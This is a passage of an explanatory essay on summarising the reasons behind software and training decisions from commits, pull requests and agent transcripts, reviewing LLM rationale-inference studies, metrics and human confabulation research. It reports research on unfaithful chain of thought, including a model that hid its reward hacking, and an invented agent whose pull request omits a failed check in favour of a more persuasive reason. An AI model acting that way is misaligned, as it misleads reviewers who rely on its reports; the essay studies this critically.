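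The context a model is given may matter more than the model itself. *Context Conquers Parameters* (2024) replaced GPT-4 with an openly available model, gave it the same context as OMG, and got messages that people rated comparable to OMG's on every criterion except comprehensiveness. With extra help in reading code changes, even a small model running on a single graphics card wrote messages that practitioners preferred to OMG's. This helps teams that can't send their development record to another company.

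*Optimization is Better than Generation* (2025) starts from a developer's message and has a language model improve it step by step with retrieved context. This makes sense for recovering reasons, since the developer may have given one that no other document contains. The team should keep the original message too, because a rewrite can turn a tentative reason into a confident one.

### Choices for whoever writes the summary

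For a commit with a short message and one pull request, a single prompt is probably enough if it requires a source for every sentence. Two steps make more sense for a long issue or session transcript, because a reader could check a dozen selected sentences but never the whole text. Argus's mistakes suggest adding a check between the steps. A person or a model would use the surrounding discussion to check whether each selected sentence concerns this change, whether a later comment overrules it, and whether it describes the option the team chose. Sun and colleagues didn't test such a check, and a model may repeat its own mistakes, so a person should do it for important decisions.

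Quoting is safer than paraphrasing for needs, constraints and rejected alternatives, where a small change of wording can change the reason. For example, paraphrasing "This might help with the loss spikes" as "to prevent loss spikes" removes the uncertainty. A program can also verify quotations, as one did for the motives in Paixão and colleagues' study. Rewording is less likely to distort goals, and paraphrasing them saves space. A reason spread over several sentences also has to be paraphrased, and the summary should cite all of those sentences.

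When sources conflict, as the two Marin accounts of the loss spikes do, the summary should include both, with the author and date of each. A tool designed to produce one coherent summary, such as Argus, may obscure the conflict. Before reporting a conflict, the writer should check whether the sources really disagree, because people change their minds during a discussion. If a developer proposes a fix on Monday and withdraws it on Tuesday, the summary can present the fix as a rejected alternative.

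Finally, the writer needs a standard way to leave a field empty. Argus often failed to do this, so a prompt should state that "no reason recorded" is a correct answer and include examples where it is. The entry should also list the documents searched. A colleague who reads "no reason recorded in the pull request or transcript" knows she could still try the team's chat, but she might take "no reason" to mean that the choice was arbitrary. Any guess belongs in a separate, clearly labelled field.

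Here is a template, filled in for the invented warm-up example:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The agent raised the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps. | Code change |
| Need | The agent wrote that this "prevents early loss spikes". | Pull request description, sentence 2 |
| Constraint | A configuration check rejected 500 steps. | Session transcript, output of the first launch |
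| Alternatives | None recorded apart from the rejected 500 steps. | Searched: pull request, transcript, issues, experiment logs |
| Why 2,000 | No reason recorded. | Searched: the same documents |
| Conflict | The pull request omits the failed check. | Pull request description, compared with the transcript |

The sources are specific sentences and outputs so that the reader doesn't have to search a whole transcript. The wording depends on the type of source. The entry for the constraint states a fact because the output came directly from the check, while the entry for the need only reports what the agent wrote.

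## Writing reasons when the record does not state them

The template for the warm-up example leaves open why the agent chose 2,000 steps. A language model could easily supply a reason, for instance that 2,000 steps give the training run time to stabilise. This is rationale inference, in which a model sees a decision, or only the resulting code, and proposes why somebody might have made that decision.

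When the record doesn't state a reason, a model can propose one from general knowledge of what makes such decisions sensible. That reason may well be right, but several reasons could usually explain the same decision. Given only that Marin's batch size changed from 8,192 to 7,680, a model might write that smaller batches improve training. It might also notice that 7,680 is divisible by three while 8,192 isn't, and guess that the hardware had changed. The second guess is correct, but only the team's retrospective rules out the first.

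An inferred reason is a justification, an argument that the decision made sense given the problem. Reporting how the decision was actually made requires evidence of what people or agents considered at the time. Engineers often choose things for good reasons, so the justification and the history often agree. They differ when the real reason was a local circumstance, such as a deadline, a missing machine or a failed check.

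### What models write when asked for a rationale

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested inferring the reasons for decisions on 100 problems in software architecture, the large-scale structure of a program. Half the problems came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the rest from issues and discussions on GitHub. Each came with a decision and the arguments people had given for it. The researchers gave a model the problem and the decision, asked it to write the rationale, and compared its arguments with the human ones.

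They tried five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) with three methods. The first was a direct request. The second was a chain-of-thought prompt, in which the model was told to work through the advantages and disadvantages before weighing them. The third split the job among five agents: one chose up to six aspects to consider, one searched the web, one analysed each aspect, one reviewed the analysis and one wrote the final rationale. The table gives averages over the five models. Precision is the share of a model's arguments that the human experts had also given, and recall is the share of the experts' arguments that the model also gave.

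| Method | Arguments per decision | Precision | Recall | Helpful | Uncertain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4.55 | 0.278 | 0.627 | 64.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Chain of thought | 5.77 | 0.237 | 0.684 | 69.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Five agents | 5.31 | 0.267 | 0.715 | 67.6% | 4.1% | 1.6% |

The paper's abstract gives precision as 0.267 to 0.278, which leaves out the chain-of-thought result. It also presents the figures in the last three columns as shares of the arguments that experts had not given, but the result tables divide by all arguments. Of the arguments that experts had not given, about nine in ten counted as helpful and 2% to 5% as misleading.

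Recall is surprisingly high for models that had seen none of the experts' arguments, presumably because many of those arguments are standard for the type of problem. Precision is low partly because the experts gave just under two arguments per decision on average, while the models gave 4.55 to 5.77. A model that wrote that many and included every expert argument would still have a precision of only 0.34 to 0.44. Even so, a reader who picks an argument at random from a model's list has only about a one in four chance of picking one that an expert gave, and the list doesn't mark which ones those are.

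Most of the other arguments are correct, according to Zhou and colleagues, but their "helpful" category measures the quality of an argument, not whether anyone held it. They define a helpful argument as a correct one that "may not be the most critical reason for making this design decision". In one case, an expert had recommended a way of testing an app because it kept the implementation simple. Llama 3 added that the approach makes code easier to test and reuse, which are good arguments for it whether or not the expert considered them.

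The models were weakest on facts specific to a project. When one team chose Debian, a version of Linux, for its software containers, the experts mentioned Debian's advantages but also the time developers would lose reworking code written for other versions. Zhou and colleagues found that the models' rationales typically lacked arguments like the one about reworking code, which require knowing what the team was running before as well as what Debian is good at.

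Inferred rationales also tend to be one-sided. Only 16% of those generated from direct requests discussed any weakness in the decision. For a decision to run parts of a .NET program as separate processes, GPT-3.5 wrote that this would use system resources more efficiently, but did not mention the overhead of passing data between the processes. With the chain-of-thought prompt, which includes an explicit request for disadvantages, its answer accounted for that overhead. This improved the justification but provided no more evidence of why the decision was actually made.

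Matching the experts wouldn't establish why the decisions were made either. On Stack Overflow, the "decision" is an answer that the asker accepted or other users voted for, and the "rationale" is its author's argument for it. One of the GitHub examples opens with "I propose" and recommends a technique for hiding servers from attackers. Such arguments show how somebody defended an option in public. They may also be why people adopted it, but that couldn't be checked in the study. A later version of the paper adds interviews with six practitioners, which can't settle this unless the six made the decisions themselves.

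All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues chose them partly to ensure that none had been trained on the discussions. With GPT-4o, only 28 suitable Stack Overflow posts would have been recent enough. No one appears to have replicated the study with current models, and a replication would need a new set of problems that weren't in their training data. Newer models would probably make fewer technical mistakes like the one about .NET, but it's less clear that they would do better on the Debian decision, where the prompt didn't include the missing information.

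### Asking a model what developers considered

People can also ask a model directly about past decisions, as in "what alternatives did the developers consider?" In *Do Large Language Models Contain Software Architectural Knowledge?*, Soliman and Keim had 14 software engineers put 236 questions to GPT-3.5 about HDFS, the file system of the open-source data-processing software Hadoop. The engineers first worked out the right answers from the project's design documents, issues and code. They gave the model no documents, but HDFS is well known, so its training data probably included much of the project's code and discussion.

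Sixty-eight of the questions concerned the reasons for decisions. About a third of the points in GPT-3.5's answers to these were correct (a precision of 0.345), and the answers covered 62% of the points in the reference answers. The model did worst on alternatives. When asked what else the developers had considered for letting the command-line tool find services, it named DNS-based discovery and a service registry. According to the reference, they had considered a distributed key-value store and a fixed configuration. All four are ordinary solutions, so someone who knows the field but not the project would have no reason to doubt the model's answer.

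In 67% of the wrong answers about rationale, including this one, GPT-3.5 gave the right type of information from the wrong place, for example an assumption that belonged to a different decision. The engineers gave the rationale answers an average of 2.7 out of 5 for trustworthiness, and lack of evidence was one of their two main complaints about the answers they distrusted. But these engineers had just studied the system, so they were better placed to doubt the answers than a colleague who asks a model because she hasn't studied it.

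In *LLMs for Software Architecture Knowledge*, Soliman, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 229 of these questions and seven other models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Precision was again low and recall higher, which they attributed to models listing every possible answer. Size was a poor guide to accuracy, as GPT-4o-mini recovered significantly more of the documented rationale than the larger GPT-4o. For a private project, a model would probably lack even the training data that helped it with Hadoop, and would have to infer everything.

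### Reconstructing decisions from the code

The models in Zhou and colleagues' study were given the decision, but someone who takes over an undocumented system has to identify the decisions as well as the reasons. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) took 30 decisions that developers had described in the issue trackers of three open-source projects, Hadoop, Cassandra and Tajo. They gave four models the matching commit message and code change, and asked for the decision. One of the researchers read all 60 answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

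Many answers described what had changed but not why. In one commit to Hadoop's scheduler, developers moved a calculation of users' resource limits out of the code that handles heartbeats (regular signals from machines in the cluster) because of a locking problem in that code. Gemini listed the classes involved but didn't mention the lock. For a commit to Cassandra, a database, Gemini listed three techniques for writing to the log but didn't say they were meant to make the log faster.

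Gemini tended to leave reasons out, while the models in the other studies supplied too many. Much of this difference probably comes from the prompts, since Zhou and colleagues explicitly asked for a rationale and Karan and colleagues asked for a decision. If so, asking a model for a reason it left out will produce a guess rather than knowledge it had withheld. Karan and colleagues attribute the missing reasons to the input, since reasons are usually recorded in issues, design documents and reviews, and they expect the problem to persist as models improve.

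Similar problems affect generated architecture decision records. In *Socratic Code Theory Recovery*, Müller (2026) deleted a small software tool's documentation and had Claude rewrite the documentation from the code and tests, without the commit history. The original had five decision records, including one on why the tool was written in Go rather than Python or Kotlin. When Claude wrote everything in a single pass, its records covered two of the five decisions and added five that had no counterpart in the original, even though Müller had given it the team's answers to a list of open questions.

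Müller describes the five additional records as invented. Some may concern real choices visible in the code that nobody had thought worth recording. The format makes it hard to tell, because a model can fill in a record's standard headings for almost any feature, and the result looks like the minutes of a discussion. The experiment also covered only one project in a single run, and a language model had written the original documentation too. The single pass missed three decisions, including one *not* to export sequence diagrams. Code rarely contains evidence of a feature that developers chose not to build.

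### Why text-similarity scores miss a wrong reason

Researchers often grade generated text by its similarity to a reference text. All four models in Karan and colleagues' study did well on one such measure, with average BERTScores above 0.81 out of 1, but many of the top-scoring model's answers contained no rationale.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word of both texts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages into an F1 score. The procedure gives no extra weight to the words that state the reason. Older measures match words more literally. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

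ROUGE-L is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the reference summary for the warm-up example is "The agent raised the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps to pass a configuration check." A model could write either of these:

- "The agent raised the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps to prevent loss spikes."
- "Warm-up is longer because a validation rule refused the old setting."

The sentence about loss spikes gives a different reason from the reference, but its first 11 words are identical. It has 14 words and the reference has 15, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 11 / (14 + 15), or about 0.76. The sentence about the validation rule gives the same reason as the reference in different words. It has 11 words and shares a sequence of only two with the reference ("warm-up" and "a"), so it scores 2 × 2 / (11 + 15), or about 0.15. BERTScore would score the paraphrase higher because it can match "refused"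 with related words, but it would also give a nearly perfect score to the 11 identical words that precede the wrong reason.

In their second experiment, Karan and colleagues added examples of earlier decisions to the prompt. Gemini's BERTScore rose from 0.828 to 0.847 because its answers now resembled the references in length and style. About half of its very long answers shrank to roughly the length of the developers' descriptions. The answers still lacked the rationale because the examples contained decisions without the reasoning behind them. *Think Before You Code* (2026), a benchmark of how well models reproduce engineers' discussions, reports a similar pattern, in which examples in the prompt led models to the correct labels but improved their arguments about trade-offs much less.

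The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. In *Think Before You Code*, models without any context had BERTScores of 0.15 to 0.22, far below the lowest score in Karan and colleagues' study. The models were doing different tasks, but the gap probably also reflects an optional rescaling in the BERTScore software that spreads the scores out. A score of 0.81 therefore means little unless the researchers also report the score for a description of an unrelated decision.

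A better method is to split each answer into separate reasons and compare them one at a time with the reference answer, as Zhou and colleagues did. Soliman and colleagues did the same because BERTScore can't separate true answers from false ones. They used a program to match answers with the reference, but it didn't recognise synonyms, so two of them read everything it had marked as false. This is slow, and like any comparison with a reference answer, it can't show whether the reason was the real one.

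### When inference is useful

For some purposes the history doesn't matter. An engineer deciding whether to keep Debian needs good arguments for and against using it today. The arguments that Zhou and colleagues rated helpful would serve her well, as long as she doesn't present them as the original team's reasons.

Inference can also guide a search. Soliman and Keim suggest looking in a project's repositories for evidence for what a model has proposed. If a model guesses that Marin's batch size changed because of the hardware, someone can check how many processors the run used before and after the change. When the search succeeds, the reason is no longer an inference and the summary can cite the log.

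The strongest case for suggesting unrecorded reasons is an old system whose developers have left. A list of possible reasons is better than nothing for a new team, particularly if it makes them pause before deleting something that looks pointless. But one convincing reason can make them stop looking for others. Suppose a model's summary gives limiting server load as the reason for a strange delay in the code. A team that has since bought a bigger server may remove the delay, then discover that it was also preventing a race condition.

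### Presenting an inferred reason honestly

An inferred reason needs a label in the same sentence, not only in a column heading or a note at the top, so that the label stays with the reason when someone copies it into another document. For example, a summariser could write "Possibly to prevent loss spikes (inferred from the code change)". If someone pastes an unlabelled guess into a commit message, it becomes part of the development record, and the next summariser will quote it accurately and cite the commit message, even though the reason was only a guess.

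One guess on its own also looks more certain than it is. A prompt should ask for several rival reasons, each with the evidence that would support it. For the unexplained 2,000 steps in the warm-up example, the entry might look like this:

| Inferred reason for choosing 2,000 | What would support it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| It was the lowest value that the check accepts. | A minimum of 2,000 in the check | Source code of the check |
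| The agent copied it from an earlier run. | The agent opened a configuration with that value before the edit. | Session transcript |
| The agent wanted to be safe from loss spikes. | The agent mentioned spikes before the edit. | Session transcript |

More than one of these reasons may be true, and the right one may not be on the list. Possible reasons are most useful when they predict different things. If a model can only generate three versions of "it makes training more stable", no search will distinguish them, and the summary might as well keep "no reason recorded".

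The best source for a missing reason is usually the person who made the decision. In Müller's most successful method, Claude began with a tree of questions about the system. It marked each question either as answered, with evidence from the code, or as open, with the role of the person who should know. Claude wrote the documentation only after the team had answered the 11 open questions. This version covered all five of the original decisions, partly because the team had named the topics when answering a question about which decision records existed. But the other two versions, for which the team's answers were added after the first draft, covered only one and two of the five. This suggests that a team should ask such questions before a model writes anything.

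It also seems wise to ask an open question, such as "why 2,000?", before showing anyone the model's suggestions. People can also make up reasons for their own past choices, and they may agree with a suggestion because it sounds plausible. The summary should then report the answer as a recollection, with a name and a date. When an agent made the decision, its transcript is a better source than a new session with the same model, which would have to infer the reason from the documents like any other reader.

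## Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A summariser can copy a reason from the record word for word and still mislead the reader, because whoever wrote the reason down may have been rationalising. People often explain their own choices sincerely but wrongly, and psychologists have long studied this.

### How people explain their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference when asked about it directly.

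In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example that came to mind in categories such as detergents. On average, memorising the relevant pair raised the share who gave the intended answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered nearly all of the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

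Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing how they decided. In one test, 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel, but some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the extract more moving. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost exactly the same effect. So people explaining their own reactions did no better than people guessing, which is roughly what a model does when it infers a rationale.

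These findings don't show that self-reports are worthless. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledge that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other factors may have mattered more to the choice than the one they manipulated. About half the students who said "Tide" after learning the word pair would presumably have said it anyway, and for them the box may have been a good explanation.

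*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and found the last one smoothest, without knowing that their order had affected her judgement. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it's less reassuring to someone reading a rationale summary to find out what would have changed the decision.

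The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

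These results can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues' participants could see the relevant attributes, and Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A developer is therefore probably a good source on how she weighed speed against memory, but a worse one on whether she chose an option because it came first in the documentation.

### Explaining a choice that one didn't make

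The word-pair experiment shows that some students must have overlooked an influence, but not which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect this kind of error in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

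Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. Some of their explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features couldn't have been reasons for the original choice. The researchers called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version in Singapore, had a similar detection rate of 16.9%.

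Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap also scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. Johansson and colleagues found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. This is a reason to worry about judging a pull request by how specific and confident it is.

The main criticism is that people notice the swap and don't say so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which later displayed the wrong photograph in eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. The total rose to 92.1% after the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been affected. Ten participants reported the first swap at the time, but 31 identified it later. Participants' pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they didn't mention.

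Johansson had already told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after his experiment ruled out participants being afraid to speak up. The two experiments also differ in ways that could matter. Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand, showed each photograph for five seconds before asking for an explanation, and made more swaps, which gave people more chances to become suspicious. Some of the original participants probably noticed the swaps and kept quiet, but how many is unclear.

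For a development record, the criticism matters more for why people give reasons that aren't the real ones than for whether they do. Ten of Grassi and colleagues' participants reported no swaps at the time, and eight of those ten said they had given reasons for the photograph in front of them. Nine of the ten had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. If they were right about what they had noticed, they knew the choice wasn't theirs and justified it anyway because the situation seemed to call for it. A developer who must fill in a box marked "motivation" is in a similar position, and a reader can't tell from the text whether she believed what she wrote.

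Telling people that a record could be wrong may help them recall what they originally decided. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces and then showed them some of their ratings changed by three points. People missed the change in nearly 41% of these trials. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked for the original ones, they gave the altered rating in only 3%. So before asking a developer to explain a decision described in a pull request, one might tell her that the description could be wrong.

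### Design documents that fake it on purpose

Some rationalisation is deliberate and even sensible. Parnas and Clements (1986) argue in *A rational design process: How and why to fake it* that nobody has ever derived a piece of software step by step from its requirements, and that probably nobody ever will.

"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" gives several reasons why software isn't designed in a perfectly rational way. Clients don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn important facts only once they have started building, and then try to save as much work as they can, so they may end up with a design they wouldn't have chosen if they had known those facts from the start. There are too many details for anyone to keep in mind, people make mistakes, and outside events force changes. Companies reuse old software because it's cheaper. Some designers just want to try out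 a favourite idea.

Parnas and Clements nevertheless recommend following an orderly process as closely as possible and writing the documents that an ideal process would have produced. An ideal process tells designers what to do next, gives managers a way to measure progress and makes the work easier for outsiders to review. If the design changes later, they say, the team should rewrite the documents "to look as if the change had been the original design". They compare this to how mathematicians publish a polished proof instead of the tortuous route by which they found it, because their readers want to know whether the theorem is true.

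However, they do keep one part of the history, a record of every alternative they considered and rejected, with their reasons for considering and rejecting it, so that they can later find out why they did what they did. They also mark missing information. Both habits would improve most of the records described so far, which seldom mention alternatives.

A document of this kind for Marin 32B would present QK-Norm as part of the design from the beginning and list tighter gradient clipping and the Muon optimizer as rejected alternatives. That would suit an engineer planning the next model, who needs to know what works and what to avoid. But somebody investigating why the loss jumped after step 80,000, or whether the team should have seen the trouble coming, would need to know that the team started without QK-Norm because its earlier models had been stable. A list of rejected alternatives wouldn't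 show this unless it gave the date and the evidence for each rejection.

I would be too generous to say that maintainers always benefit, though.

Suppose a team chose a library only because one developer wanted to try it. A maintainer who knew that would feel free to replace it, but one who read only the rationalised document would see a plausible engineering reason to keep it. Similarly, in the warm-up example, a colleague who read "prevents early loss spikes" might be reluctant to shorten the warm-up, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

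As evidence that their approach works, Parnas and Clements cite a requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software, which testers and developers were still using years after it was written. This shows that such documents can be useful, as Parnas and Clements claimed, but not that they describe the past accurately.

Version-control software can keep earlier drafts, so modern teams can both give maintainers a polished document and leave the history intact for investigators. But a summariser may read only the polished document and present it as an account of what happened. Some teams also combine all of an agent's commits into one when they merge a pull request, which removes the intermediate steps from the main history.

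### When models leave out what influenced them

Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that anticipates the best-known tests of language models. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when Maier pressed them. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help people solve the problem. They all credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

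The version for language models works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Since only the hint has changed, it probably caused the switch, although researchers have to allow for models sometimes changing their answers at random.

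Turpin and colleagues introduced an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote explanations that justified the wrong answers without mentioning the hints.

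Agarwal and colleagues describe a related test in which a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. The model picks option B, "plausible", with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options are swapped, it picks B again, which now means "implausible", with the explanation that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might find it convincing.

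In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model in six settings, each with a deliberate flaw it could exploit to earn rewards. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings its chain of thought mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. This result is the closest to AI development, where an agent may also find a way to pass a test without solving the problem.

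An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still be partly true. The hint may have led the model to consider an answer that it then found real arguments for, just as the order of the stockings may have influenced people who really did compare them. But the explanation still omits the factor that changed the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted hints, which can seem artificial. It used paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the same question with the rivers reversed. A model that consistently answers "yes" to both contradicts itself, so at least one of its answers has a cause other than the explanation it gave, such as a preference for "yes". This pattern appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%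 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable in one experiment and almost perfect in the other, but neither percentage is a general rate at which models rationalise. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many in which nothing had pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Paired questions also miss any influence that leaves the two answers consistent.

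### From short questions to long design work

These experiments show that a model can write a fluent chain of thought that omits a decisive influence, but not how often this happens when an agent spends hours designing a training run. The models tested are now old, and the rates for today's coding agents could be higher or lower.

Some features of design work should make rationalisation easier to detect. The session transcript contains evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's explanations, such as the failed configuration check in the warm-up example. A long task may also require the agent to work through intermediate steps in writing, which gives an investigator more to compare with the final explanation.

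Hidden influences are harder to detect in design decisions than in the multiple-choice experiments, where each question had a right answer and the researchers knew which hint they had planted. In a design decision, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of warm-up might both be reasonable, so a hidden influence wouldn't necessarily produce a visible mistake. The prompt for a long session may also contain dozens of possible influences, such as a number in an old configuration file or a line in the vendor's instructions. Finally, the experiments examined reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. A model writes a pull request after the decision, to persuade a reader, so there is even less reason to assume that the pull request gives the real cause. A counterfactual re-run can test whether it does for a particular decision.

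### How rationalisation enters the record

The simplest cause is that developers and agents usually write the description of a change after the code works. By then they know which attempt succeeded, and it's natural to describe the change as if they had been aiming for it all along. In the warm-up example, the agent leaves out the failed check because the problem no longer exists when it writes the pull request. Writing the description sooner wouldn't fully solve this, since Nisbett and Wilson's participants were often wrong even when they explained themselves immediately.

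A pull request is also a request for approval. "A check rejected 500, so I tried 2,000" may prompt the reviewer to ask why not 1,000, whereas "prevents early loss spikes" sounds like good engineering. An author may choose the more persuasive reason without thinking of it as dishonest. Compulsory fields and warnings from a tool like CoMRAT can add to the pressure. A company writing documentation for a regulator has similar incentives.

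In experiment reports, people fit hypotheses to results they have already seen. Suppose a team tries ten changes that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement through random variation. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team then writes "we expected a longer warm-up to help" above the lucky result, a summary will report a coincidence as a successful prediction. This is easier to spot if the hypothesis was recorded and dated before the run, as Marin's instructions ask agents to do in their logbooks. The summariser also needs to see the other nine runs.

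Finally, the summariser can invent a rationalisation that isn't in the record. Marin's two accounts of the loss spikes differ over the cause, but a model asked for one clear explanation may write that the team added QK-Norm because it had traced the problem to the attention mechanism, even though neither document supports so neat an explanation.

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, built an agent that adjusts electricity generation to demand on the German grid, and had a language model explain each action in a sentence. They selected cases in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction although its own planner rated an opposite action higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. The models cited correct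 numbers but presented the mistakes as caution about costs, smoothing of demand or following the forecast.

The models never saw the scores that the planner used to choose between actions, so they guessed its reasons and presented the guesses as explanations. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record how they selected the 20 cases, all from about eight days of data, and they warn against quoting the rates on their own. The prompt also asked why the agent had chosen the action, which presumes that there was a good reason. They suggest asking instead whether the available information justified the action, but haven't tested whether this helps. A prompt for rationale summaries could likewise ask what the record shows about how the decision came about before asking why it was made.

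## Checking a summary's claims against the record

Whether or not a stated reason was the real one, anyone with the development record can check whether a summary reports it correctly. The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims that each make sense on their own.
2. Search the record for passages that bear on each claim.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found, and link it to the passage.
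4. List the reasons in the record and note which ones the summary leaves out.

A summary can omit the failed check that forced a change even if every claim in it is correct, so checking shouldn't stop after the third step. Whoever lists the reasons should do so before reading the summary, because reading it first would influence what they look for.

Splitting a sentence carelessly can change what a claim means. "The agent wrote that a longer warm-up prevents loss spikes" is a claim about a pull request, and the pull request is enough to support it. Without the first four words, it becomes a claim about training, which needs evidence from training runs. The splitting prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) guards against this by having the model identify the relationships in a sentence, such as attribution, cause and order in time, before splitting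 it.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a team is building a coding assistant that runs on laptops. It chooses a language model with 3 billion parameters (3B) over one with 7 billion (7B). A summary of the decision contains 12 claims:

| | Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team chose the 3B model over the 7B model. | Supported | Pull request |
| 2 | The 7B model needs more memory than the target laptops have. | Supported | Experiment log |
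| 3 | The team rejected the 7B model because of its memory use. | Supported | Review comment: "can't ship the 7B, it won't fit" |
| 4 | The team preferred the 3B model because it answers within a second. | Supported | Issue |
| 5 | The team considered the loss of accuracy acceptable. | Supported | Team chat |
| 6 | The loss was two percentage points. | Contradicted | Experiment log: five points |
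| 7 | The security team wanted users' code to stay on the laptop. | Supported | Issue |
| 8 | The 3B model's licence allows commercial use. | Supported | Pull request |
| 9 | The 3B model had already passed a safety review. | Supported | Team chat |
| 10 | Trial users complained about slow answers. | Supported | Issue |
| 11 | The complaints prompted the team to look for a smaller model. | Not found | Nobody connects the two. |
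| 12 | The 3B model drains the battery less. | Not found | Nobody mentions the battery. |

Nine of the 12 claims have support, so the summary's precision is 9/12, or 0.75. A colleague read the record first and found 10 stated reasons for the choice. The summary covers six of them (claims 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9), so its recall is 0.60. The F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67.

F1 is convenient for ranking summarisers, but it can't be used to work out what to fix. It gives the wrong accuracy figure the same weight as the remark about the battery, which may well be true. It also weights all missing reasons equally. Suppose the four missing reasons are the launch date, a quicker download, a plan to reuse the model on phones and a failed attempt to compress the 7B model. Hardly anyone will need to know about the download, but an engineer who doesn't know about the failed attempt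 may spend a week repeating it.

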